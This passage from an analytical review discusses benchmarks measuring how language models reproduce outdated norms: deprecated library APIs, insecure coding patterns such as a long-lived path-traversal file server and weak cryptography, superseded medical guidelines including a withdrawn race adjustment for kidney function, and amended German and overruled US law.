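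The table supports this explanation only weakly. A library with many old contexts in the sample would score badly whatever its changes were like, and Pandas, PyTorch and Transformers all have many. Comparing scikit-learn with SciPy is more informative. Scikit-learn's rate stayed under 20% although 45% of its prompts were old, while SciPy's reached 30% to 50% with only 14% old. SciPy's contexts were also more alike, which fits the explanation. But SciPy's result comes from just four pairs, and seaborn doesn't fit, since it had the lowest similarity and a rate of up to 60%. PyTorch's 21 pairs also supply 40% of the prompts, so that one library strongly affects the overall figures.

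### Newer tests

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model writes the newer of two functions. Most later benchmarks test whether it can write code for a stated version, which may be an old one. *VersiCode* (2024), an early example, scored completions by exact match with the original text. LibEvolutionEval, by Kuhar and colleagues, covered eight libraries, and models did better on it when given documentation for the right version. Cipollone and colleagues object that most of LibEvolutionEval's items concern functions that never changed, and that its score doesn't distinguish calls that belong to the wrong version from calls to functions that never existed.

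Matching names also doesn't show whether the code works. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) therefore introduces VersionExec, a benchmark that runs each program under an old and a new release of the library. VersionExec excludes every task whose generated solution passed under both releases, since such a task can't reveal a version error.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 328 hand-written Python problems, each for a named version of one of 26 libraries, and checks the answers with hidden tests. One problem asks for a plot with version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a charting library. GPT-4o-mini failed it by using the parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The best models of the time solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Most of the library versions date from 2021 to 2023, within the training period of most of the models,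 so many of the failures must have a cause other than an early training cutoff. Not all of the failures involve outdated practices, since the models did worst on newly added features and best on functions whose behaviour had changed.

Tests on Rust, a programming language with a new release about every six weeks, gave almost the opposite ordering. *RustEvo^2* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) turned 588 changes to Rust's interfaces into programming tasks. Ten models, each with information about the relevant interface in the prompt, passed on average 65.8% of the tasks on newly stabilised functions, 40.4% of those on deprecated functions and 38.0% of those on changed behaviour. However, there were only about 24 tasks on deprecated functions, and individual models' pass rates on them ranged from 21% to 75%.

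The training cutoff also mattered in the Rust test. Without the extra information, five models passed 56.1% of tasks about changes made before their cutoffs and 32.5% of tasks about changes made after. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Liang and colleagues also describe a task in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used an older, less safe way of handling memory, although Rust had stabilised a better function "well before" the model's cutoff. But they date the function to March 2024 and the cutoff to April 2024. One month leaves little time for code using the function to accumulate, so the example is better evidence of a shortage of new text than of a preference for old text.

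The models in both tests are now several generations old. The broadest test of newer models is *LibEvoBench*, from June 2026. It covers 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, and compares functions that stayed the same across those versions with functions that changed, appeared or disappeared. The models had to complete calls in real code, name a function from its description, and list a function's parameters from memory. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, averaged 92.3 out of 100 on unchanged functions and 86.1 on changed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.8 and 78.5.

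These scores are high, but telling the models which version to use did not improve them. Cipollone and colleagues first added a description of the missing function to the prompt, without its name, and accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points. When they then added a comment with the library's version number, accuracy stayed about the same. The gap between changed and unchanged functions was widest for the newest releases, and distance from the models' training cutoffs did not explain it.

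The remaining version errors are mostly in the parameters. When GPT-5.5 listed parameters from memory, 4% to 6% of those it gave belonged to another version of the function, whereas it named a function missing from the target version in at most about 1% of cases. Wang and colleagues did not test parameters. Deprecated calls may be more common than the 1% rate for missing functions, because *LibEvoBench* counts a deprecated function as present for as long as the official documentation lists it. The correct answer is whatever the original programmer wrote, so a model that copies a programmer's deprecated call can get full marks.

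*Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (Rasyidi and Faiz, July 2026) tested 17 models on writing programs in Qiskit, a library for quantum computing. Each request named version 0.43, 1.3 or 2.0, and a program passed only if it ran without an error or a deprecation warning. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 72% of the time for version 0.43, 43% for version 1.3 and 85% for version 2.0. The best score any model got on version 1.3 was 51%.

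The low scores for 1.3 may be partly due to the scoring. Version 2.0 removed many interfaces that the 1.x releases had deprecated, so in 1.3 an old call often still works but produces a warning. Some models also seem to have written for a newer version than the one requested. When GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, wrote programs for version 1.3, 25% passed on 1.3 and 69% passed on 2.0. Version errors can therefore come from code that is too new for the requested version as well as from outdated code.

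Stronger models also failed differently from weaker ones. Deprecation warnings made up 284 of Opus 4.7's 485 failures, while Llama 4 Scout had 35 warnings and 901 import errors, so its programs usually crashed trying to load something that didn't exist. A program that crashes on its first lines never reaches a deprecated call, so these counts don't show that stronger models are more likely to use old interfaces. The counts also include programs written for one version and run on another, where a warning often isn't the model's fault. Even so, they suggest that as models improve, a larger share of the remaining problems will be calls that work today and stop working after an upgrade.

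### What completion tests leave out

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, between 77% and 91% of completions called neither the deprecated function nor its replacement, so every deprecated usage rate was calculated from a minority of the completions. Many of the others were probably reasonable. Liu and colleagues, who reused the 145 pairs, give an example in which the program must decide whether an object is close enough to its goal. Of five completions for that prompt, one used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement `torch.linalg.norm`, and three measured closeness in other ways, with functions such as `torch.abs` and `torch.isclose`. The original metric would exclude those three, whether or not they worked. It would also miss calls to deprecated functions outside the 145 pairs.

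Sampling several completions can reveal deprecated calls that don't appear in the most probable one. Liu and colleagues sampled five per prompt and kept the prompts for which at least one completion contained a deprecated call. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model with a cutoff of February 2024, this produced 3,043 training examples covering 81 deprecated functions, all from code in which the programmer had used the new version. The count shows that a somewhat newer model still writes deprecated calls, but it doesn't give the rate, because prompts that produced none were excluded.

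Completing a single line is also a much narrower task than what people now ask of coding agents, which can read documentation, run a program and fix what fails. Cipollone and colleagues defend testing models without tools by arguing that an agent still writes most calls from memory and looks something up only when it notices a gap. An agent has no reason to look up an old call that runs normally. They also let three models reason at length before answering questions about PyTorch. Scores rose, but the gap between changed and unchanged functions still widened with each release.

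Running the code helps when the wrong version causes an error. Misra and colleagues showed models the error message from a simple test and let them try again, which raised GPT-4.1's success on the hidden tests from 48.5% to 63.4%. Agents did better in eight of nine set-ups when they could run programs. With one search tool, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 41.7% to 55.3%. An agent can also read the current documentation, although *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cautions that a model may not follow it.

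Deprecated calls are harder to catch this way because they still run. By default, Python hides most `DeprecationWarning` messages unless the main script makes the call, so an agent may see no warning. The agent may also install an old release of the library, as recent models often do, and the call may not be deprecated yet in that release.

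## Testing for insecure coding habits inherited from old code

A test for deprecated interfaces only has to look for a function's name. Insecure code is harder to find because it usually does what the user asked, and the weakness shows only when somebody attacks it. Testers therefore attack the finished program or search it for known mistakes. They also have to distinguish insecure practices that were once officially accepted from those that never were.

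A *hash function* turns any input into a short string of fixed length. Programs use hash functions to check that a file has not changed, for example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made one such function, SHA-1, a federal standard in 1995, and in December 2022 told users to phase it out by the end of 2030. Practical attacks on an older function, MD5, have existed since 2004. But Beego, a framework for building websites, used MD5 to generate cache keys in code that was the subject of a 2024 vulnerability report, according to *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026).

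Other practices, such as pasting a user's input into a database query, were never safe, but tutorials taught them. These practices have no withdrawal date that a tester can compare with the model's training cutoff.

### How one unsafe file server spread

Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced one unsafe piece of code over 15 years. The code is a short program for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and lets visitors download files from one folder. It joins the path in a visitor's request to the folder's location and sends back whatever file it finds there, without checking that the file is inside the folder. An attacker can therefore write a path that leads out of the folder and read other files on the server, a flaw called *path traversal*.

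The oldest copy found was posted in 2010 on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing snippets of code. A commenter warned in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, but someone replied that they had tested the code and it was safe. A similar exchange followed in 2018. The code reached a Mozilla community document in 2015, and the flaw stayed there until 2022. The code also appeared in two Stack Overflow questions, one with more than 758,000 views, and several Node.js courses taught it.

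The developers who tested the code probably used a web browser or curl, a common command-line tool for fetching web pages. By default, both remove the part of an address that leads out of the folder before sending the request. The dangerous request never reached the server, so the code looked safe. Attackers can use software that sends the address unchanged. Nobody posted a working demonstration, which would have settled the argument.

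To find out how far the code had spread, the researchers searched GitHub for its typical function names and found 40,546 projects. A scanner flagged 8,397 suspicious files, of which 4,489 ran automatically. The researchers placed a marker file outside the shared folder and tried to download it. This confirmed the flaw in 1,756 projects, with a median severity score of 9.1 out of 10. The real number must be higher, because nine of the 30 most popular projects that had failed to start automatically proved vulnerable when the researchers ran them by hand.

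Only 63 projects fixed the flaw, or 14% of the 464 whose maintainers received full details. The researchers did not contact most of the unpopular or abandoned projects. Most of the vulnerable copies therefore stayed public, where companies could collect them as training data.

Akhoundali and colleagues also asked eight chatbots (counting the modes of Microsoft's Copilot separately) to write a file server, ten times each, and then attacked the results:

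| Request | Vulnerable programs |
| --- | --- |
| A file server, with no mention of security | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| A follow-up request to make that program secure | 42 of 80 (53%) |
| A secure file server, requested from the start | 56 of 80 (70%) |

These figures are dated because they come from GPT-3.5 and other chatbots of its period, but newer systems still have trouble with this type of flaw. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six current coding agents in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. On tasks involving paths and files, the agents produced working and secure code in 24% of attempts. With one added sentence about security, three of the four retested agents reached about 50%. These tasks are harder than writing a small file server, so the percentages don't show how much the models have improved.

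Asking for security clearly helped in the chatbot test, but more than half of the programs were still vulnerable however the researchers asked. A request for "secure" code sets a goal but doesn't specify the missing check. The follow-up request may have worked better because the chatbot then had a finished program to inspect, but it also gave the chatbot a second attempt, and the whole comparison used only one task. GPT-3.5 and Copilot's "balanced" mode never produced a secure program with any of the three requests.

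The test doesn't show that the chatbots copied the 2010 snippet, because joining the requested path to the folder's location is the most obvious way to write a file server. A programmer who had never seen the snippet could easily make the same mistake.

### Security interfaces in 2024 and 2026

Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *R+R*, provide a better measure of change over time, because they repeated part of a 2024 study of GPT-4 by Mousavi and colleagues. They used 12 Java programming tasks, such as encrypting text, storing a key and opening a secure connection. Each task had three wordings, and each model answered each wording 30 times, which gave 1,080 programs per condition. The researchers first discarded programs that did not compile or did not use the requested interface. They then counted how many of the rest misused a security interface:

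| Model | No mention of security | General security instruction | Retrieved documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (2024 study) | 65.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.5% | 53.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.6% | 17.7% | 14.2% |

The general instruction was to write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms. It halved GPT-5.5's misuse rate but lowered Llama's by only five points. For the last column, the researchers searched a collection of official documentation, guides, sample programs and known mistakes, and added the five most relevant passages to the prompt. This *retrieval* helped both models, and helped Llama far more than the instruction had.

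The two models also benefited from different material. Llama did best with secure sample programs that it could imitate. GPT-5.5 could make better use of written advice, and when it received only descriptions of mistakes to avoid, its valid programs contained no detected misuse. However, the descriptions came from a list of 13 mistakes in the 2024 study, and the researchers graded the programs against the same list, so GPT-5.5 saw the relevant grading criteria in advance. The result shows that a strong model can follow written security rules, but it doesn't show that the model will think of rules nobody has written down.

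Lu and colleagues also told the models to ignore the retrieved passages. Misuse rose to 38.4% for Llama and 18.5% for GPT-5.5, still far below the rates without passages. Security advice in the prompt seems to affect what a model writes even when the user tells the model to disregard it.

Their task-by-task results show that GPT-5.5 still misused an interface in 373 programs. By a rough count, 15% of these involved outdated algorithms, with broken hash functions in 28 and insecure modes of encryption in another 28. GPT-4 used encryption or signing keys that were too short in 65 programs, while GPT-5.5 did so in none. Most of GPT-5.5's other mistakes were passwords or keys written directly into the code, and secure connections that did not properly check the other computer's identity. No standards body ever recommended either habit, but both are common in sample code.

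The wording of the prompts probably caused some of this. Every prompt asked for a complete program in a single class, with a main function to test it. A program like that has no user or configuration file to supply a password, so the easiest solution is to write one into the code. The prompts also required code compatible with Java 8, released in 2014, which may have made older habits more likely. GPT-5.5 also ran with its reasoning switched off, so it may do better in normal use.

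Results varied greatly with wording, even within one task. All 28 broken hash functions from GPT-5.5 came from one of the three wordings of the hashing task, and the other two wordings produced none in 60 programs. GPT-4 had used a broken hash in only two of 29 valid programs for the wording that produced GPT-5.5's failures. GPT-5.5 can evidently produce better hash functions, but something in that wording led it to use an old one. A tester who had used a single wording could have measured GPT-5.5's rate of broken hashes as either 0% or 93%.

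### Old algorithms and half-learned corrections

The simplest form of outdated cryptography seems to be declining. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined code from real ChatGPT conversations, 264 of which involved hash functions. Most of the violations it found in those 264 involved MD5, SHA-1, or encryption that cannot detect tampering. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found no MD5 in the programs it examined, but many of them used plain SHA-256 to protect passwords.

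SHA-256 works well for checking whether a file has changed but poorly for protecting passwords, because its speed helps anyone who steals a list of hashed passwords guess the originals. Functions such as bcrypt, Argon2 and PBKDF2 are deliberately slow, so each guess takes longer. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that models often make this mistake, choosing SHA-256 over stronger alternatives such as PBKDF2. The models seem to have learned that SHA-256 replaced MD5 without learning that passwords need a different kind of function. A test that searches only for the names of banned algorithms would pass this code, so the tester has to check what each algorithm is used for.

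Human programmers are a poor model for learning secure coding. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) cites an older study by Egele and colleagues in which 88% of 11,748 Android apps misused at least one cryptographic interface. Models writing Rust made the same kinds of mistake and also called functions that do not exist.

The replacement of RSA, now under way, is much larger. Many programs use RSA to sign files, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break it. In August 2024, NIST published a standard for ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist such computers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a timetable for the change in March 2025, which *Nothing Breaks* (2026) summarises. Under it, organisations should have a plan by 2028, complete the most urgent changes by 2031, and finish by 2035.

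RSA is not yet outdated everywhere. *Assessing and Enhancing Quantum Readiness in Mobile Apps* (2025) found no sign of quantum-resistant algorithms in the production Android apps it analysed. But models are likely to keep recommending RSA after it becomes outdated, because text that teaches it has accumulated for decades.

Strong models can replace RSA with a post-quantum algorithm when a user asks. Alquwayfili (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, gave agents a working file signer that used RSA and told them to convert it to ML-DSA. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each succeeded in both attempts, passing all 40 checks. Among smaller models that can run on local hardware, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 36 of 40 attempts, but in only 4 of 40 with a context window a quarter of the size. Qwen3-Coder-30B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning failed all 40 of theirs.

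Twelve of the failed programs could sign a file and verify their own signature. They failed only when OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, read their keys or when the checker tested other requirements. In some, the code that wrote the keys and the code that read them shared a mistake, so a test that used both passed. The file-server developers had a similar problem because the browser they tested with hid the flaw.

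Alquwayfili named the new algorithm in the instructions, so the experiment measures ability rather than habit. To measure habit, a tester could ask the model for a program that signs files, without naming an algorithm, and count how often it uses RSA. A second version of the request could add that the signatures must stay trustworthy until 2040. If the model switches to ML-DSA only in the second version, it has learned the new standard but does not yet use it by default.

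### Is old code the cause?

Insecure output may have less to do with old code than it seems, because the user may not have mentioned security or the model may not have considered how an attacker would use the program. In some of the best recent evidence on this, Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, told six agents only what each program should do, and ran hidden tests of function and security. The agents' programs worked in 74% to 91% of tasks, but were both working and secure in only 16% to 25%. The researchers chose difficult cases with a known vulnerability, so these figures do not describe ordinary AI-written code.

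Wu and colleagues then added one sentence to the request, asking for a secure program free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other agents gained about 16 and 17 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. For the first three agents, many of the original failures occurred because the request hadn't mentioned security. Even with the reminder, though, most of their programs were still broken or insecure.

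The agents did worst on flaws that depend on the application's purpose. Their code was secure in 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, which mostly require a check close to the affected code, but in under 1% of attempts at tasks where the program had to withhold certain information. The reminder barely helped with the withholding tasks. Removing old code from the training data would probably not fix this, because a model can't work out from general coding habits which customer details a particular company wants to keep private.

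Other results from the same study support the old-code explanation. Security experts read 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 had the most word-for-word copies of the six models. But memorised code can't explain every failure. The 35 Java scenarios came from vulnerabilities in companies' own codebases, which the models are less likely to have seen. The agents secured 17.8% of attempts at these, compared with an average of about 22% on the 115 scenarios from publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. The Java set contained more of the difficult types of flaw, which may account for the gap, but these results don't suggest that agents write safer code when they have no vulnerable original to remember.

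Flaws in a project's existing code are a separate cause of insecure output. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure C and C++ code in 91% of attempts when similar code elsewhere in the project was secure, and in 42% when it was not. The model could clearly still write the secure version despite its old training data. A smaller effect appeared even when agents wrote a new web application beside unrelated ones. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Flaws that could not occur in the new application made little difference, which suggests that agents copy particular patterns rather than becoming careless around bad code.

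Vendors' figures are less informative. *Broken by Default*, from Cobalt AI, reports that 44% of the programs from seven mostly older or cheaper models passed its checks, but the company used its own tool to determine what counted as a flaw. In a smaller test, an instruction to write secure code lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and made almost no difference to code that allocates memory. Cobalt AI attributes this to the training data, because most C code online omits the necessary check. This may no longer hold for the best models, since memory safety was the area where Wu and colleagues' agents did best, and three of them reached about 50% with a reminder.

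A model that writes insecure code may still be able to write the secure version. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) found that models' internal activity distinguishes vulnerable code from secure code more accurately than the models' answers do. They used that activity to adjust the choice of each token, which raised the share of secure code from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, by 8.9%. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar signal in Llama 3.1 8B. But repairing a flaw is harder than recognising it. In *SecProbe* (2026), agents had to repair vulnerable projects without breaking them, and the best combination of model and software fully succeeded in 28% of runs.

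The two explanations also overlap. Lu and colleagues suggest that when a request leaves out a detail, the model fills it in with whatever pattern was common in its training data. If so, a vague request would make the old habit more likely to appear. A successful security prompt shows that the model could have written the secure version, but old data may still be the cause, because an explicit instruction can override a learned default.

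Changing the training data is a more direct test. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran a security scanner over 113,811 Python functions and removed the 6,965 (about 6%) that it flagged. They trained one copy of a small model called CodeT5 on the full set and another on the filtered set. On a database task, the first copy pasted the username into the query, while the second correctly passed it separately. Most of the other programs were too broken to judge, and the researchers call their evidence weak. Both copies had also learned from other code before the experiment. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) found that further training on cleaned code improved the general quality of a larger model's output, which is not the same as security.

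Better experiments could separate the explanations:

| Experiment | If old code is the main cause | If missing reasoning is the main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train two models from scratch, one without the insecure examples | The filtered model writes safer code without a reminder | Both models write equally insecure code |
| Invent a library with a safe and an unsafe function, and vary how often the training text uses each | Unsafe calls rise with their share of the text | Unsafe calls stay about as common |
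| Give one model more time to reason, without mentioning security | Flaws stay about as common | Flaws become rarer |

The invented library would give the cleanest result, because no earlier code could affect it. Krestnikov's experiment with small models offers a template. The reasoning experiment is the cheapest. Wu and colleagues ran every agent at its highest reasoning setting and still found mostly insecure programs, so extra reasoning is not enough by itself. They did not run the same agents at a lower setting, so the size of reasoning's effect is unknown.

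Most teams can't retrain a commercial model, but they can vary the request. *CIPHER* (2026) writes each cryptographic task in three versions. One includes plausible bad advice, a neutral one asks for production-ready code without security guidance, and a detailed one states the security requirements in full. If a model fails the neutral version but passes the detailed one, the team can fix much of the problem by writing better requests. If it fails even when the request names the required algorithm or check, clearer wording probably won't be enough, and the team needs a different model or an automatic check on the output.

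## Testing for superseded medical, legal and safety standards

No tool rejects outdated advice about antibiotics or rental contracts the way a compiler can reject a call to a function that no longer exists. A tester can instead take the old and new answers from a register of changed norms and check which one the model gives.

The test also needs answer options that were never correct. If a model gives the old answer 30% of the time and almost never gives any other wrong answer, it has probably learned the old standard. If it gives other wrong answers just as often, it is probably guessing.

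### Medical reviews that changed their conclusions

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built a test from systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the studies on a medical question. They collected abstracts from 2000 to January 2024 of reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in systematic reviews and updates many of them as new studies appear. They used GPT-4o-mini to turn each abstract into a question and a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", which produced 16,501 questions. Two annotators checked a random sample of 100 and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

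Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the research questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. The annotators checked all 512 by hand. One was whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers said that large, well-designed trials were still needed, so the verdict was "not enough information". The verdict changed to "supported" in 2019, when the reviewers concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk, although the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against antibiotic resistance.

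Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory. The researchers scored the answers once against the outdated verdicts and once against the latest ones. They used macro F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases for each verdict and averages the results.

| Model | Answers matching the outdated verdict | Score on outdated verdicts | Score on latest verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
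| DeepSeek V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 |

Vladika and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. A model that chose among the three verdicts at random would match the outdated one about a third of the time, and with 512 questions its result would usually fall between 29% and 37%. Only DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and Mistral scored above that range. Llama and OLMo scored better on the latest verdicts than on the outdated ones.

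A model's general style of answering could also explain much of the pattern. "Not enough information" was the outdated verdict for 237 of the 512 questions (46%) but the latest verdict for only 160 (31%). A model that always gave this answer would match more outdated verdicts than any of the eight models did, and would score about five points lower on the latest verdicts than on the outdated ones. A model that always answered "supported" would score about five points higher on the latest verdicts. Cautious models therefore look more outdated than confident ones, regardless of whether their knowledge is current. Only Llama's difference, 7.4 points, is larger than these answering styles alone would produce.

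The researchers found a plausible reason for old verdicts to persist. They searched OLMo's public training text for the title of every review, and the average number of appearances fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. But a title doesn't show which verdict the surrounding text reports, and Cochrane often keeps the same title when it updates a review. OLMo, the only model with searchable training data, is also a poor example of the problem because it was one of the two models that did better on the latest verdicts.

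In a small retrieval test, the researchers searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and added the abstract of the first result to the prompt. Scores on the latest verdicts rose for all five models tested, from a gain of 3.2 points for DeepSeek to 16.2 points for Qwen, but the best score was still 42.2 out of 100.

The study therefore shows that models from 2023 to early 2025 were bad at recalling a review's conclusion when it had changed, but it offers only weak evidence that they preferred the old conclusion. Repeating an outdated conclusion of "not enough information" is also different from recommending a treatment that doctors have abandoned.

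### Guidelines that replaced earlier advice

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates outdated answers from other errors. Its 721 multiple-choice questions cover differences between successive guidelines from the same organisation. Each offers the current recommendation, the older one, two plausible recommendations that match neither guideline, and "I don't know".

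GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the older one 15.1%, and one of the two invented ones 2.9%. The older recommendation made up 84% of its wrong choices, compared with about a third if its errors had been random. Across all 14 models tested, that share ranged from 55% to 85%.

This is much better evidence that models hold outdated norms. It may overstate the effect somewhat, because a recommendation that doctors once followed is probably more convincing than options invented by a language model. It may also understate the effect, because each question named the guideline and its year. Patients rarely do that, and a date can help a model give the current answer, as the test on Vietnamese addresses showed.

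The models also didn't favour old advice in general. When Guan and colleagues asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. Among current guidelines, accuracy was gradually lower for more recent publications, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because newer guidelines have had less time to accumulate citations and discussion.

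*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found a similar pattern with medical reversals, in which a standard treatment lost its official support, such as routine beta-blockers after certain heart attacks or vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures. Without documents to consult, all 12 models were nearly perfect on 33 reversals that had happened years before. On recent reversals, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 87% of the time, GPT-4o 76%, and a small Qwen model 61%. The recent questions may have been harder, but the results also fit the earlier arithmetic, in which mentions of a new practice take years to outnumber mentions of the old one in the training text. GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested separately, answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents.

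Scoring is harder when models write out their advice instead of choosing an option. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. They graded recognition of the change, clinical correctness and completeness separately. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but it included every relevant part of the revision in only 77.9%.

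Most incomplete answers had faults other than outdated content, such as a missing condition or the wrong strength of recommendation. For Qwen3-4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, 41.5% of answers left out or misapplied some part of the revision, but only 5.9% kept outdated content. The other faults can still matter to patients. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and judged 144 incomplete, 61 of which they considered clinically incorrect. Testers would greatly exaggerate the problem of outdated content if they counted every incomplete answer as outdated, and they would miss many real errors if they checked only whether the model noticed the change.

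### A withdrawn formula that survives in the numbers

Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The 2021 version dropped this adjustment because researchers had rejected the idea that race is a biological category. The adjustment can harm patients by making their kidneys look healthier than they are. It would raise an estimate of 55 to 64, and doctors commonly treat a value that stays below 60 as a sign of kidney disease.

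In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) put nine questions about race-based medicine to four commercial chatbots. Several of the chatbots still recommended the race-adjusted formula for kidney function. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* later put the same questions to Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. Its answers on lung capacity and brain size correctly rejected the racial premise, but some other answers repeated the chatbots' mistakes.

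As with code, a model that rejects the formula when asked about it may still apply it. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, therefore measured the adjustment from the models' estimates. They invented 20,000 patients with random values for age, sex, creatinine and race, and asked each model to estimate kidney function. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the official one:

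estimate = (creatinine terms) × γ^age × δ (if female) × ε (if Black)

The fitted value of ε shows how much the model raises its estimate for a Black patient when everything else is equal.

| Source of the estimate | Factor for Black patients |
| --- | --- |
| 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| 2021 equation | none |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4 nearly reproduced the withdrawn factor. It doesn't seem to have used the 2009 equation, though, because its average estimate was 111.7 and the equation's was 97.4. It apparently learned that estimates for Black patients should be higher by about that factor. Gemini 1.5 Pro made almost no adjustment, so models of that generation could avoid the old norm. All three models are now several generations old, and these figures don't show how their successors behave. The method would work on newer models, and on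 any other formula where a tester can change one detail and hold the rest constant.

### Amended statutes and overruled cases

Testing legal knowledge is more complicated because an old rule can still be correct for old events. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests both current and earlier law with questions about German statutes. In one question, a tenant objects to the end of a lease by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because, since 1 January 2025, the law has required only a readable text that names the sender. Under the previous version, the tenant would have needed a signed letter.

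The researchers wrote 115 questions of this kind about legal changes after November 2024, which was later than the training cutoffs of the two models they tested. With no documents to consult, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome in 40.0% of cases and fully applied the right version of the law in 13.9%. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the figures were 24.3% and 5.2%. When given statutes filtered by date, both models fully applied the right version in 70% to 75% of cases.

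Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would have been right about half the time. ChatGPT-5.1 did worse than that and never declined to answer, as one would expect from a model that confidently applied the old rule. But the models were instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided, and this part of the test included none. Claude declined 22 times, perhaps for that reason, so the exact figures may not reflect ordinary use.

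Other questions required the earlier law. In March 2017, German police needed a judge's order to take blood from a suspected drunk driver if a judge was available. That August, a new law removed the requirement for such cases. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the correct outcome in 49.6% of cases about events before a change, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 35.4%. A model that always applies current law would fail these questions. For legal norms, the register described earlier therefore needs the start and end dates of each version, and every test question needs to include the date of the events.

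A low rate of outdated answers can be badly misleading when a model also gives few correct ones. *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 and a Norwegian model built on it on numbers from Norwegian law. All of the correct values had taken effect by January 2025, at or before the models' stated cutoffs. Only 5.6% of each model's interpretable answers were outdated, but Gemma 4 gave 23 correct answers, 26 outdated ones and 419 that were wrong in some other way. A model has to know a body of law fairly well before outdated rules become its main problem.

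US courts can also change the law by overruling a precedent, an earlier decision that other courts had to follow. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases, giving each model the full text of the later opinion and asking which earlier case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73.3% correctly and GPT-5 71.2%. GPT-5 scored 82% on opinions since 1954 but 35% on those from 1810 to 1881, although this oldest group had only 17 pairs.

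Reading long opinions well matters for legal research, but a test of that skill doesn't show whether a model would rely on an overruled case. To test for reliance, a tester could ask for a legal argument without naming the precedent. For example, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, which had required courts to defer to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. A tester could ask for a brief defending an agency's reading of a law and count how often the model cites *Chevron* as if it were still binding.

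### When the answer key is out of date

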